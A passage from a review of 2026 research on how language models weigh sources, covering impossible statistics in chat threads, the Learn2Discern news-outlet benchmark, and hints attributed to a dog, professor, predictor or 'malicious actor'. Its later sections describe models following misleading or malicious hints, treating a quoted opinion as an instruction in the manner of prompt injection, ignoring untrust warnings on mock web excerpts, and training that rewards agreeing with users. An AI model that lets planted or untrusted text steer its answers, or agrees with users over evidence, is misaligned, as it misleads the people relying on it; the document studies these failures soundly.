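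In one trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst reported 49%, with an interval of 48.97–49.03%. The model wrote that the interval "seems unrealistically precise" and "Something seems off," but still decided to give the analysis "significant weight" and to estimate "around 52–55%". Using the midpoint of that estimate, 53.5%, gives an SPI of (53.5 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.86. Weighting the four sources equally would have given about 74%.

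The SPI becomes unstable when other sources agree with the analyst. Suppose the analyst reports 75% and the others report 85%, 82% and 45%. The mean of the other three is 70.7%, which is 4.3 points from the analyst's figure, so raising the estimate by one point raises the SPI by 0.23. When the others report 45%, 48% and 45%, a one-point increase adds only 0.03. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare SPI values only between threads with the same level of agreement, and their main results come from threads in which no other source agrees with the analyst.

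In those threads, a sound method with valid statistics had an average SPI 0.445 higher than a bare claim. Emphasising rank in the senior colleague's message made no measurable difference. Disclosing a conflict of interest raised the SPI by 0.018 across all threads, although one might expect a decrease. But some of the disclosures sound more like credentials. In one health thread, the analyst's supposed conflict is having used the same model to predict a spring outbreak two weeks before the state noticed it.

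### What the models can catch in isolation

To test whether the models could recognise the errors at all, Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked them to review it as a statistician. A review counted as a success only if it identified the specific error, because under this prompt all six models also criticised every valid claim.

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Four models caught between 89% and 100% of the flaws in evidence that was present but inadequate, but they differed substantially in how often they also flagged sound evidence. A high detection rate alone therefore didn't show that a model could distinguish inadequate evidence from sound evidence.

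The next table compares the reviews with the chat threads. The detection figures cover Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Qwen and OLMo. The other columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged across all six models. Pradhan and Goley calculated this share by switching each source between its high and low figures and measuring how far the estimate moved. If all four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

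| Subject and error | Identified in isolation | Share with bare claim | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention: interval too narrow | 95–100% | 23% | 60% | 47% |
| Marketing: p-value too low | 0–7% | 39% | 77% | 79% |
| Health: correlation too high | 75–97% | 37% | 74% | 79% |

Pradhan and Goley found that, averaged across the subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. That average combines three quite different results. In the retention threads, all six models gave the analyst less weight when the interval was impossible than when it was valid, but still far more than when the analyst made a bare claim. In the marketing threads, the models almost never identified the error, even in isolation, so it is very unlikely that they noticed it and ignored it.

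The health threads are the best evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. Most reviews identified the excessive correlation, yet every model gave the analyst more weight when he or she reported the impossible value than when the value was valid. This is perhaps because a higher correlation normally indicates a better model, so 0.97 looks impressive to anyone who doesn't check whether it is achievable.

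Technical language alone had little effect on the models, since describing an unsuitable method gave a source little more influence than a bare claim. This seems to conflict with Guan's finding that physics vocabulary can make meaningless statements more persuasive, but the texts differ because Pradhan and Goley's analyst misapplies real techniques to a specific task. OLMo was more easily misled than the other models. When asked which source was most credible in the marketing threads, it chose an analyst who offered statistics and an unsuitable method 95% of the time.

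That question came from a separate test without numerical estimates, which ruled out the explanation that the models were only drawn towards a number they had just read. In the retention threads, Opus 4.5 named the analyst as the most credible source 98% of the time with valid statistics and 52% with the impossible interval. For Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 98% to 72%. But in the health threads, both models still chose the analyst at least 98% of the time.

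### Questioning a figure and then using it

The models' reasoning sometimes contains the right objection. Opus 4.5 called the retention interval "extraordinarily narrow", but then described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous one and answered 75%, an SPI of 1. OLMo's reasoning raised a possible error or "p-hacking" (trying many analyses until one gives an impressive result), but it also answered 75%. In a health thread, Opus wrote that a correlation of 0.97 could be a sign of overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its data too closely, but later listed the same correlation among the analyst's strengths. In the SMeL Test, Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly failed to apply its own warning about fan fiction.

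One of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen reasoning traces to check an automated classifier. The researcher found that 24 traces questioned the analyst's claim, 87 endorsed it, and 6 discounted it. Since only 6 traces discounted the claim, at least 18 of the 24 that questioned it did not discount it. At least 11 traces both questioned and endorsed it, because 24 and 87 add up to 111, which is 11 more than the number of traces. The classifier's totals were similar, at 21, 92 and 7, but it disagreed with the researcher about whether 19 of the traces questioned the claim.

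These 100 traces came from all six presentations, so they don't give the rate for impossible statistics alone. Some of the models' doubts may have been about valid claims, which a model could reasonably question briefly and then accept. GPT-5.4 isn't included because OpenAI doesn't release its reasoning traces.

Using the analyst's figure can be reasonable even when the interval is impossible. The analyst may have calculated the retention rate correctly and the interval wrongly. The other sources give a guess and two second-hand numbers, and none describes a method, so a careful person might still prefer an analysis of 2,400 accounts. The experiment has no true retention rate, so the SPI can't show which estimate is most accurate. It is much harder to defend giving the analysis nearly the same weight whether or not its statistics are possible.

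### Three prompts for more careful checking

Pradhan and Goley tried to get five of the models to check the sources by adding one of three instructions to the original prompt. The generic instruction told the model to evaluate all sources critically. The statistical one told it to check that each source's statistics were internally consistent and to flag any that weren't. The checklist named the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size, and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed a check. In practice, nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing what was wrong, so its results show roughly the best a prompt could do.

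The generic instruction never reduced a model's trust in the impossible statistics by more than 0.02, and it raised OLMo's by 0.08. This table shows the SPI under the other two instructions. In each pair, the first number is for impossible statistics and the second is for valid ones.

| Model | Original prompt | Statistical instruction | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
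| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective doubt and that the models became more sceptical of everything. They count doubt as selective only if trust in impossible statistics falls while trust in valid ones rises. This standard is too demanding, because a model that already gives valid statistics plenty of weight shouldn't have to give them more.

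The gap between the two numbers is a fairer measure, and the checklist widened it for all five models. It grew from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus, from 0.08 to 0.23 for Sonnet, and from almost nothing to 0.14 for Haiku and 0.12 for Qwen. OLMo's grew only from 0.06 to 0.11, which may be noise. Opus also did well with the statistical instruction, which doesn't mention any specific error. Its SPI fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

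With the checklist, Opus and Sonnet gave an analyst with impossible statistics about as much weight as any other source, or slightly less. This is an improvement, but Sonnet's SPI for valid statistics also fell by 0.30. Qwen and OLMo gave impossible statistics more weight with the checklist than without it. The paper's conclusion that such prompts aren't a dependable defence is correct, but "blanket skepticism" is a poor description of what Opus did.

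In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested a sceptical prompt on much stranger evidence. They took 203 medical questions, each with reports of the clinical trials needed to answer it, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models whether the new treatment worked better than the alternative, allowing "uncertain" as an answer.

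The models mostly accepted the trials. Without the reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the absurd replacements, so they could partly recognise these as implausible. The sceptical prompt made them more cautious in both multiple-choice and free-form answers, but it did little to help them tell the original treatments from the replacements. In the multiple-choice test, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was as much as 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the originals.

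In some traces, the models explained the absurdity away. One suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat and possibly absorbable material. But the questions were about what followed from "these studies", and someone taking an exam might answer on that basis without believing that SIM cards heal people. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the evidence they receive, and don't propose exactly when models should stop doing so.

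In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, extra assurances about where a claim came from also failed to help two models take its source into account.

### Style and validity inside the network

Pradhan and Goley also looked for traces of these judgements inside Qwen and OLMo, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple test that researchers train to detect a property of the text from these numbers.

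To build a probe for sound methods, the researchers averaged the activations for messages with a sound method and for messages with an unsuitable one, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new message by how far its activations lie in that direction. If a probe trained on retention threads also works on health threads, it is probably detecting something more general than the vocabulary of retention.

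They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen message of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen message of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across subjects, the probes for sound methods reached 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but the probes for valid statistics reached only 0.52 and 0.56, about chance. When the models read the analyst's message on its own, the probes for valid statistics reached 0.87 and 0.88.

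Pradhan and Goley infer that both models represent a method's appropriateness similarly across subjects, and that combining sources suppresses the signal for numerical validity. They suggest that the training data explains this. In published text, technical descriptions of methods are a good sign of quality, but nearly all statistics are consistent, so a model gets little practice at checking them. Later training doesn't seem to make up for this. Over four successive stages of OLMo's training, the difference in SPI between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

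The finding about methods is fairly solid. The researchers checked that message length, shared vocabulary and the density of technical terms couldn't fully explain it. After they removed the effect of length, OLMo's score was still 0.79.

The claim that a validity signal exists in isolation and then disappears is weaker. The scores for isolated messages count a consistently wrong probe as a success. A probe trained on the retention claims often scored the health claims backwards, probably because one error is excessive precision and the other is a correlation that is too high. The same probe separated valid from impossible marketing p-values fairly well in Qwen and perfectly in OLMo, although Qwen identified that error in only 1% of its reviews and OLMo in none. The probe may have detected a visible feature, such as extra zeros, rather than a signal that the number was impossible.

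Some of the information remains in the threads too. Within the retention threads alone, a probe could distinguish the two intervals in OLMo with an AUC of 0.995. Only the signal that works across subjects fell to chance. A model might have such a signal if it had learned a general rule for spotting bad statistics, but not if it only registered the different digits.

### Tracing what changes the answer

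A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, causal tracing damages part of the model's input and checks which repairs restore the original answer. Pradhan and Goley added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's description, which changed the estimate. They then restored the undamaged activations at one layer and one part of the text at a time. If the model's expected first digit is 7 before the damage, 5 after it, and 6 after a repair, the repair has recovered half of the effect.

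In Qwen, repairing the analyst's description made the most difference in the lower layers. From around layer 50 of 64, the position where the model writes its answer mattered more. The pattern was almost identical for valid and impossible statistics, which is consistent with the model handling both the same way. The description had the most influence when the analyst stood alone, and little when most of the other sources agreed.

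The measurement is too coarse to distinguish an estimate of 71% from one of 79%, and in the health threads it even places an estimate of 10.5% below one of 2.5%. The researchers also had the models skip their written reasoning, so the tracing covers only what happens before a model starts to deliberate. The three Claude models and Qwen, though, gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones whether reasoning was on or off.

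In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found a similar failure, with a partly different cause, across twelve models and more than ten million trials. They separately measured whether a model could judge a proposed answer and whether it then used that answer. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In some science problems, the rate reached 99.4%.

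Kawada and Kellis could read the result of a Llama model's check from its activations. Shifting the activations in the direction that should strengthen this result barely changed the model's answers, although the same intervention did change a Gemma model's answers. The Llama model therefore had a signal that it didn't use, whereas Pradhan and Goley found no general signal in their models. Training needs to connect a model's checks to its answers if the signal exists, but otherwise the model has to learn to check first.

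The models also gave too little weight to what they believed before seeing the evidence. Kawada and Kellis describe the change from a model's earlier beliefs to its answer with this equation:

final log-odds = w × earlier log-odds + effect of the evidence

By Bayes' rule, w should be 1. In their arithmetic tests, it was between 0.20 and 0.65. One of their problems is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, but a faulty calculator returns 137. Suppose a model initially considers 127 nine times as likely as 137. If w is 0.4, those odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, before the effect of the calculator's report is counted. The report then needs to favor 137 by only about 2.4 to 1, instead of 9 to 1, to make the two answers equally likely.

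Another experiment by Kawada and Kellis gives reason to be careful with reasoning traces. When they altered a model's answer from the inside, its stated verdict could change to match. A sentence such as "the analyst's method is the most rigorous" may therefore justify a number the model had already chosen.

### From one number to a written summary

An estimate has to combine four sources into one number, so even a little trust in the analyst changes the result. A passage like those in Ahdritz and Kleiman's filtering task, however, can omit a doubtful fact. To filter out the analyst completely in the retention thread, the assistant would have to use the mean of the other three sources, about 82%, and lose anything useful in the analysis.

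The model also has better options when it writes a summary than when it gives a number. It could report that three sources put retention between 80% and 85%, that the analyst's model gives 49%, and that the analyst's confidence interval is impossible for 2,400 accounts. A reader could then ask the analyst to check the calculation. If the model answers 53.5%, a reader can't tell that anything is wrong unless the model's brief explanation mentions it.

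A summary can also make the problem worse by repeating the interval. "Retention is 49% (95% CI 48.97–49.03%)" sounds more certain than any other estimate in the thread, and a grader that checked only for faithfulness to the sources would pass it.

The SPI can't measure this because there is no single number to place between the analyst and the others. A tester could instead ask for a paragraph, first with the valid interval and then with the impossible one, and count how often the paragraph repeats the interval, presents 49% as the answer, or includes a warning. If models check the figures, warnings should appear mainly with the impossible interval. If warnings are equally common with both, the models have learned to add them without checking the figures.

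## How far a named source moves a model's answer

A model can check an impossible confidence interval, but it usually can't check a figure from an unfamiliar newspaper and has little except the newspaper's name to judge it by. Two experiments from 2026 measured how far a named source moves a model's answer, though neither tested summaries. The models replied with a single number in one experiment and a letter from A to D in the other, so they couldn't leave the source out or attach a warning to its claim.

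### Asking again after a news outlet disagrees

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* introduced the Learn2Discern benchmark in July 2026. A model first answers a numerical question, such as how many countries there are in Africa. The researchers then tell it that a real news outlet gave a certain figure and ask, "What do you think now?" The difference between the two answers measures how far the outlet moved the model's answer.

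The 4,248 questions come from trivia collections, real search queries, World Bank statistics and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The figure attributed to the outlet is either the true value or a third, half, double or triple that value. The 132 outlets fall into six equal groups, one for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. Their reliability scores combine several existing sets of ratings. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials with 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.

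The test varied outlets and figures independently, so a reliable outlet was wrong about as often as a fringe one, and following the better outlets would not have made a model's answers more accurate. But a single trial contained no evidence of this, so there was still good reason to give a careful newspaper more weight.

The researchers judge the models by three axioms. To find out whether these match what people want, they surveyed 299 US chatbot users, matched to the population by age and sex:

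| Axiom | What the model should do | Agree | Would trust a violator less | Would use it less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | Change its answer more for a more reliable source | 96% | 83% | 84% |
| Truth discernment | Change its answer more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Correct defence | Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 84% | 74% | 76% |

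Each percentage is the share of people who answered above the midpoint of a nine-point scale. The source discernment figures come only from the second wave of 144 people, because the first wave saw an example with a small wording inconsistency.

The third axiom is harder for a model to follow than for people to endorse, because survey respondents knew which answer was correct, while a model doesn't know whether its first answer is right. Under the rule that Yang and Yeung used in training, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should defer to a source that is right 90% of the time. Some of the answers it abandons will be correct, so a model that follows the first axiom well must sometimes break the third.

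### Popularity counted for more than reliability

Source discernment is the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Truth discernment replaces reliability with the claim's improvement on the first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Africa has 54 countries. If a model first answers 50, it is off by 4. A claim of 53 is off by 1, so its improvement is 4 − 1 = 3. A claim of 40 is off by 14, so its improvement is 4 − 14 = −10. The model should move further toward 53 than toward 40.

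Across all the models, the size of the change in an answer barely correlated with the named source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). When a model changed a wrong first answer, the new answer was further from the truth 51% of the time.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
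| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.001 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer and larger models were better at judging claims but generally not at judging sources. When the researchers compared four older models with newer ones from the same developer, truth discernment rose in all four comparisons. Source discernment rose in one, fell in another (from GPT-4o to GPT-5) and stayed about the same in two. In four comparisons of smaller and larger models, truth discernment rose with size in three. Source discernment rose in two, but by less than 0.03 each time. The researchers suggest that a model can judge a claim by general reasoning, but judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not reliably supply.

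Both correlations share a weakness: they measure changes in the units of each question. Suppose an ideal model's answer moves 90% of the way towards a reliable outlet's figure and 30% of the way towards a poor one's. If the model's first answer is 50 and the reliable outlet reports 100, the answer changes by 45. If the first answer is 5 million and the poor outlet reports 10 million, it changes by 1.5 million. The poor outlet seems to have far more influence, so even this ideal model would score well below 1 across a mixed set of questions.

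The truth scores have a similar problem, because very false claims leave more room for a model to change its answer. A model that always moved halfway towards the claim would change an answer of 50 countries by 2 after a correct claim of 54, and by 56 after a false claim of 162. It would score poorly on truth discernment even though it treated both claims the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's negative score therefore doesn't mean that it preferred falsehoods.

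For sources, the researchers also used a measure that doesn't depend on units. They paired outlets that gave the same figure for the same question and counted how often the model's answer moved further for the more reliable one. This happened in 51% or 52% of pairs for every model, where chance is 50%. Ties count as half, which pulls the result towards 50%, but not by enough to hide a large effect. If half of all pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the answer moved further for the more reliable outlet in 54% of the remaining pairs.

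A better measure would be how far the model's answer moved towards the claim, as a fraction of the distance between its first answer and the claim. This is the Source Preference Index from the previous section, with the model's first answer in place of the other sources' mean.

### Rating an outlet and using the rating

A model's answers might not reflect an outlet's reliability because the model rates the outlet wrongly, or because it rates the outlet correctly but doesn't use the rating. To separate these causes, the researchers had the models rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. They also prompted the models to change their answers a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones.

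The models' ratings of outlets correlated at 0.41 with the external reliability scores, so they judged outlets moderately well. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The researchers conclude that models fail both at rating outlets and at applying those ratings, and that even perfect ratings wouldn't solve the problem if models applied them only in part.

The correlation of 0.46 is hard to interpret, though. The problem with units keeps the highest possible score below 1, so the models may have applied their ratings more consistently than a score of 0.46 would normally indicate. But they rated each outlet after seeing its claim. A model that judged a figure absurd could have rated the outlet lower and kept its own answer for that reason, which would produce a correlation even if the rating had no effect on the answer.

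Asking for a rating first raised source discernment, measured against the external scores, from about 0.03 to 0.089. If reliability influenced the answers only through the ratings, one might expect a value nearer 0.19 (0.41 × 0.46). Part of the gap could arise because the 0.41 describes ratings by outlet, which vary less than ratings in single trials. The rest is consistent with the suspicion that the models' ratings partly reflected the claims.

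Other prompts involved trade-offs. Telling the models to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment but worsened truth discernment, because they changed their answers too readily. Asking them to decide first whether their original answer was correct made them keep more correct answers. This instruction differs from Pradhan and Goley's checklists, which were about the evidence inside a message.

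### Did the outlet really say it?

A model might reasonably ignore the outlet's name, because there is only the user's word that the outlet gave the figure. If a user claims that Reuters put the number of African countries at 162, Reuters most likely never reported that.

To address this objection, the researchers ran 8,000 more trials on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini with two new prompts. The first stated that the model had searched the web and verified the outlet's figure. The second presented the figure as a search result. For GPT-4.1 mini, source discernment was 0.037 with the first prompt and 0.034 with the second, compared with 0.029 with the original. For GPT-5 mini, it was 0.014 and 0.002, compared with 0.023. None of these differences was statistically significant.

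With 2,000 trials for each result, the margin of error is about 0.044. The reply therefore rules out the idea that these two models have strong source discernment that doesn't show when they are given hearsay, but it can't rule out a small improvement. The "search result" was also a single sentence, whereas a real page has a layout, an author and other claims that might help a model judge it.

Models tended to make better use of outside figures on question sets where their own first answers were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and question set. So in a data void, where a model knows little and most needs a source, it may also be worst at deciding whether to believe one.

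### When the track record is in the prompt

Models do better when the prompt includes a source's track record, so they don't have to recall it. In Guan's village experiment, the prompt showed that one forecaster had been correct 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times out of 20. When the two made new river forecasts, all six models gave more credence to the better forecaster's. The difference ranged from 15.5 points out of 100 for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5 27B. When asked whom to consult, the models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time.

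Each forecast had only two possible outcomes. A reader who starts at 50% and takes the forecasters' records at face value should give the better forecaster's prediction a probability of 90% and the other's 50%, a difference of 40 points. Qwen's difference was almost exactly 40 points, while Llama's was less than half that.

These results suggest that Learn2Discern's low scores come partly from the difficulty of recalling and applying the reputations of 132 outlets. Stating a source's accuracy in the prompt should therefore solve much of the problem, but it mostly failed in the second experiment, which used much smaller models.

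### A professor, a friend and a dog

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. For each of 800 questions per model, they picked one option, right or wrong, and added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)." In other versions, the opinion came from "my friend" or "a professor".

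The researchers collected 500 answers to each question without a hint and 500 with each hint. For the smallest budget, used with SmolLM3 3B, they collected 200 instead of 500. They calculated the share of answers, p, that chose the suggested option with and without the hint, and expressed the difference as a log-odds shift, the change in ln(p/(1 − p)).

The dog's opinion produced an average shift of 2.40 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4 E2B. The professor's opinion produced average shifts of 3.86 and 3.42, respectively. If Qwen originally chooses an option 25% of the time, a shift of 2.40 raises that to 79%, and a shift of 3.86 raises it to 94%.

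Attributing an answer to a friend had almost exactly the same effect as attributing it to the user's dog. This suggests that the models mainly responded to the user mentioning an answer at all. That is partly reasonable, since a person who writes "my dog thinks it's C" may be giving their own guess as a joke. Some of the reasoning was less sensible. SmolLM3 wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is," and then chose a different option from the dog's.

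The model's answers were easier to influence on some questions than on others, whoever gave the hint. When the friend's opinion moved the model a lot on a question, the dog's usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the three models. The average shift hardly depended on the model's initial probability of choosing the option, as long as that was between 10% and 90%.

For Guo and colleagues' results, the weight *w* on the model's earlier beliefs in Kawada and Kellis's equation was between 0.92 and 1.09. This is close to the ideal of 1 and far above the values in Kawada and Kellis's own arithmetic tests. The two studies used different questions, models and measurements. Kawada and Kellis calculated the probability of an answer directly, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the models had reasoned freely. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

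### A predictor that is worse than chance

A dog has no known accuracy, so there is no correct weight for a model to give the dog's answer. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the dog with a predictor of stated accuracy. They told the model that the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

Bayes' rule gives the correct response. Suppose the predictor names option C. If C is the right answer, the predictor had a probability of r of naming it. If another option is right, the predictor had to make a mistake, which has probability 1 − r, and then pick C from three wrong options. The probability of that is (1 − r)/3. The odds of C should therefore change by a factor of

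r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r)

and the log-odds should shift by ln(3r/(1 − r)).

At r = 25%, the shift is ln 1 = 0. A predictor that is right a quarter of the time on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so its choice contains no information. At 10%, the shift is ln(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1. This predictor does worse than guessing, so its choice of C is evidence against C. A model that gave all four options equal probability should lower the probability of C from 25% to 10%.

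The next table compares this benchmark with the average shifts on 200 questions per model. The researchers tested 5% but not 10%.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

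Every observed shift was toward the option the source named. Without a hint, Gemma and Qwen each chose that option 49% of the time. When a predictor described as never right named it, Gemma chose it 73% of the time and Qwen 79%, although both should have ruled it out.

As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift rises by 5.89. Qwen's rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by only 0.40. Reversing the formula gives the accuracy that would justify each observed shift. For Gemma, this was between 60% and 73% whatever accuracy the prompt stated, so it gave too little weight to excellent predictors as well as too much to terrible ones. For Qwen, it was between 71% and 96%.

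The models can move away from an option when the prompt explicitly includes an opinion against it. When the prompt included a professor who thought the answer was *not* C, the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. However, the models failed to infer from a source's low accuracy that its recommendation counts against an option.

The benchmark holds only if the predictor spreads its mistakes evenly. Kawada and Kellis derive a more general version in which a wrong answer counts for more if the source would rarely make that particular mistake. If a source always picks the same tempting option when it is wrong, its choice of that option is weaker evidence, and the shift is only ln(r/(1 − r)). Such a source would have to be right more than half the time, instead of more than a quarter, before a model should move towards that option at all. Real sources often make predictable mistakes,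 so a model couldn't work out exactly how far to follow them from a stated accuracy alone.

### Malicious sources and distrust warnings

Guo and colleagues also attributed the opinion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". This greatly weakened the hint, but answers still shifted toward the suggested one by an average of about 0.44 in both models. A source that wants to mislead should, if anything, make the answer it suggests less likely.

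In its reasoning for one case, Gemma wrote that it had to "adhere to the instruction" and choose the malicious actor's option. Qwen also once took the sentence for an instruction. Both had apparently mistaken a report of someone's opinion for a command, the same confusion that prompt injection exploits. In other cases, the same models noted the malicious intent and rejected the option.

An average of 0.44 hides some large effects. Among questions where the suggested option was wrong, the researchers used Qwen's responses to the friend's hint to select the 20% where its answers were easiest to influence. On these questions, the malicious hint raised the share of answers choosing the wrong option by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a comparable random selection. Someone trying to mislead a model could therefore use harmless-looking hints to find the questions where it is most easily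 influenced.

The test closest to active filtering put the hint inside a mock excerpt from an external question-and-answer page. Some versions of the prompt warned that the excerpt was untrusted and told the model not to rely on its suggested answer. A model that followed this instruction would have answered as if the excerpt weren't there, with a shift of 0. All the options suggested to Gemma were wrong, as were 188 of the 200 suggested to Qwen.

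| Model and source quoted in the excerpt | Shift without warning | Shift with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, professor | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma, dog | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, professor | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The warning reduced the excerpt's influence but left much of it in place. If Qwen would otherwise choose an option 25% of the time, an excerpt quoting the professor would raise that to about 65%, despite the warning. Even quoting the dog would raise it to 47%.

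Putting the dog's opinion in an excerpt also increased its effect on Gemma's answers. On the same questions, the shift was 1.9 when the user mentioned the dog directly and 3.2 when the excerpt did. Qwen showed no such increase.

These models are very small by the standards of late 2026. Guo and colleagues chose them because collecting hundreds of reasoned answers to every question is expensive, and they don't claim that large models behave the same way. GPT-5's low source discernment in Learn2Discern shows that a capable model can also neglect a source's reliability, but nobody has tested how GPT-5 responds to a predictor with a stated accuracy of 5%. The failures of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in the SMeL Test look similar to those of the small models after a warning, although the SMeL Test counts sentences in a summary rather than changed answer letters.

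### How training could teach a model to follow anyone

Guo and colleagues offer one possible explanation for the positive shifts. Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers and penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model gets a reward R whenever it chooses the option that the user suggests, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting. The model's best strategy is then to add R/β to that option's log-odds. R/β doesn't depend on the source's reliability, so the reward pushes the model towards a good source and a useless one by the same amount.

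The researchers tried this on a tiny model with an invented task. One source answered about 47.5% of four-option questions correctly, for which Bayes' rule gives a shift of 1. The other source only guessed. Before the reward training, the model had learned to respond correctly to both. Afterwards it also followed the guessing source, though still less than the informative one.

Real training rarely rewards agreement so directly, but people who rate a model's answers may prefer those that agree with them. Guo and colleagues had no access to intermediate versions of the real models, so they couldn't check whether such ratings had trained the models to agree. If they had, warnings added to a prompt would be working against a tendency learned in training.

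### Training a model to resist false claims

Training can also have the opposite effect. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each model answered a question with no added text, then answered it again after a sentence in which a user, a document or both asserted an answer. Most models relied somewhat more on documents than on users.

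The researchers measured how often a model kept a correct answer when a source asserted a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when a source asserted the right one. They call a model "impressionable" if it keeps fewer than half of its correct answers but accepts at least half of the corrections. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the questions and the type of source.

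Li and colleagues then trained two models in two ways. Standard training used only questions without assertions. In mixed training, 30% of the questions had no assertions, and in the other 70% a user, a document or both asserted right or wrong answers. Each time, the model learned to give the correct answer.

| Model | Training | Correct answers kept | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25% | 86% |
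| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 38% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixed | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard | 31% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | Mixed | 67% | 65% |

Li and colleagues call the models with mixed training "selective" because both percentages are above 50%. But the models also accepted far fewer corrections than before, so they may only have become less likely to change their answers in general, like the model that Yang and Yeung trained with a single setting.

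A simple calculation shows that the models learned more than that. A model that accepted 70% of all claims, true or false, would keep about 30% of its correct answers, for a total of about 100. The excess over 100 therefore roughly measures how well a model tells helpful claims from harmful ones. With mixed training, this excess rose from 10 to 32 for Qwen and from 11 to 24 for Llama.

Whether the training improves overall accuracy depends on how often sources are wrong. Qwen's accuracy rose from 10.7% to 51.7% when the assertions were wrong and fell from 96.7% to 89.6% when they were right. Ignoring cases in which the user and the document disagree, the training raises Qwen's overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of assertions are wrong. For Llama the threshold is about 22%. A search engine that usually finds good pages might do better with a model that hasn't had this training, while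 one that often runs into data voids would benefit from it.

During training, however, the models could improve only by comparing each claim with what they already knew or could calculate, which in Learn2Discern's terms is truth discernment. The training didn't teach them to judge sources, because the examples contained no information about whether a particular user or document was reliable. In the mixed training set, users and documents were each right in about 55% of the examples that quoted them, so the models had no reason to prefer one to the other.

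That skill would help little with pages like the Brownsville website, where a model has no earlier answer to keep. To learn to judge sources, a model would need training examples in which it can't check the claim itself and the right response depends on who made it. Yang and Yeung's training came closer by stating each source's reliability, but on the web a model would usually have to estimate that reliability too.

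## Falsehoods repeated across several web pages

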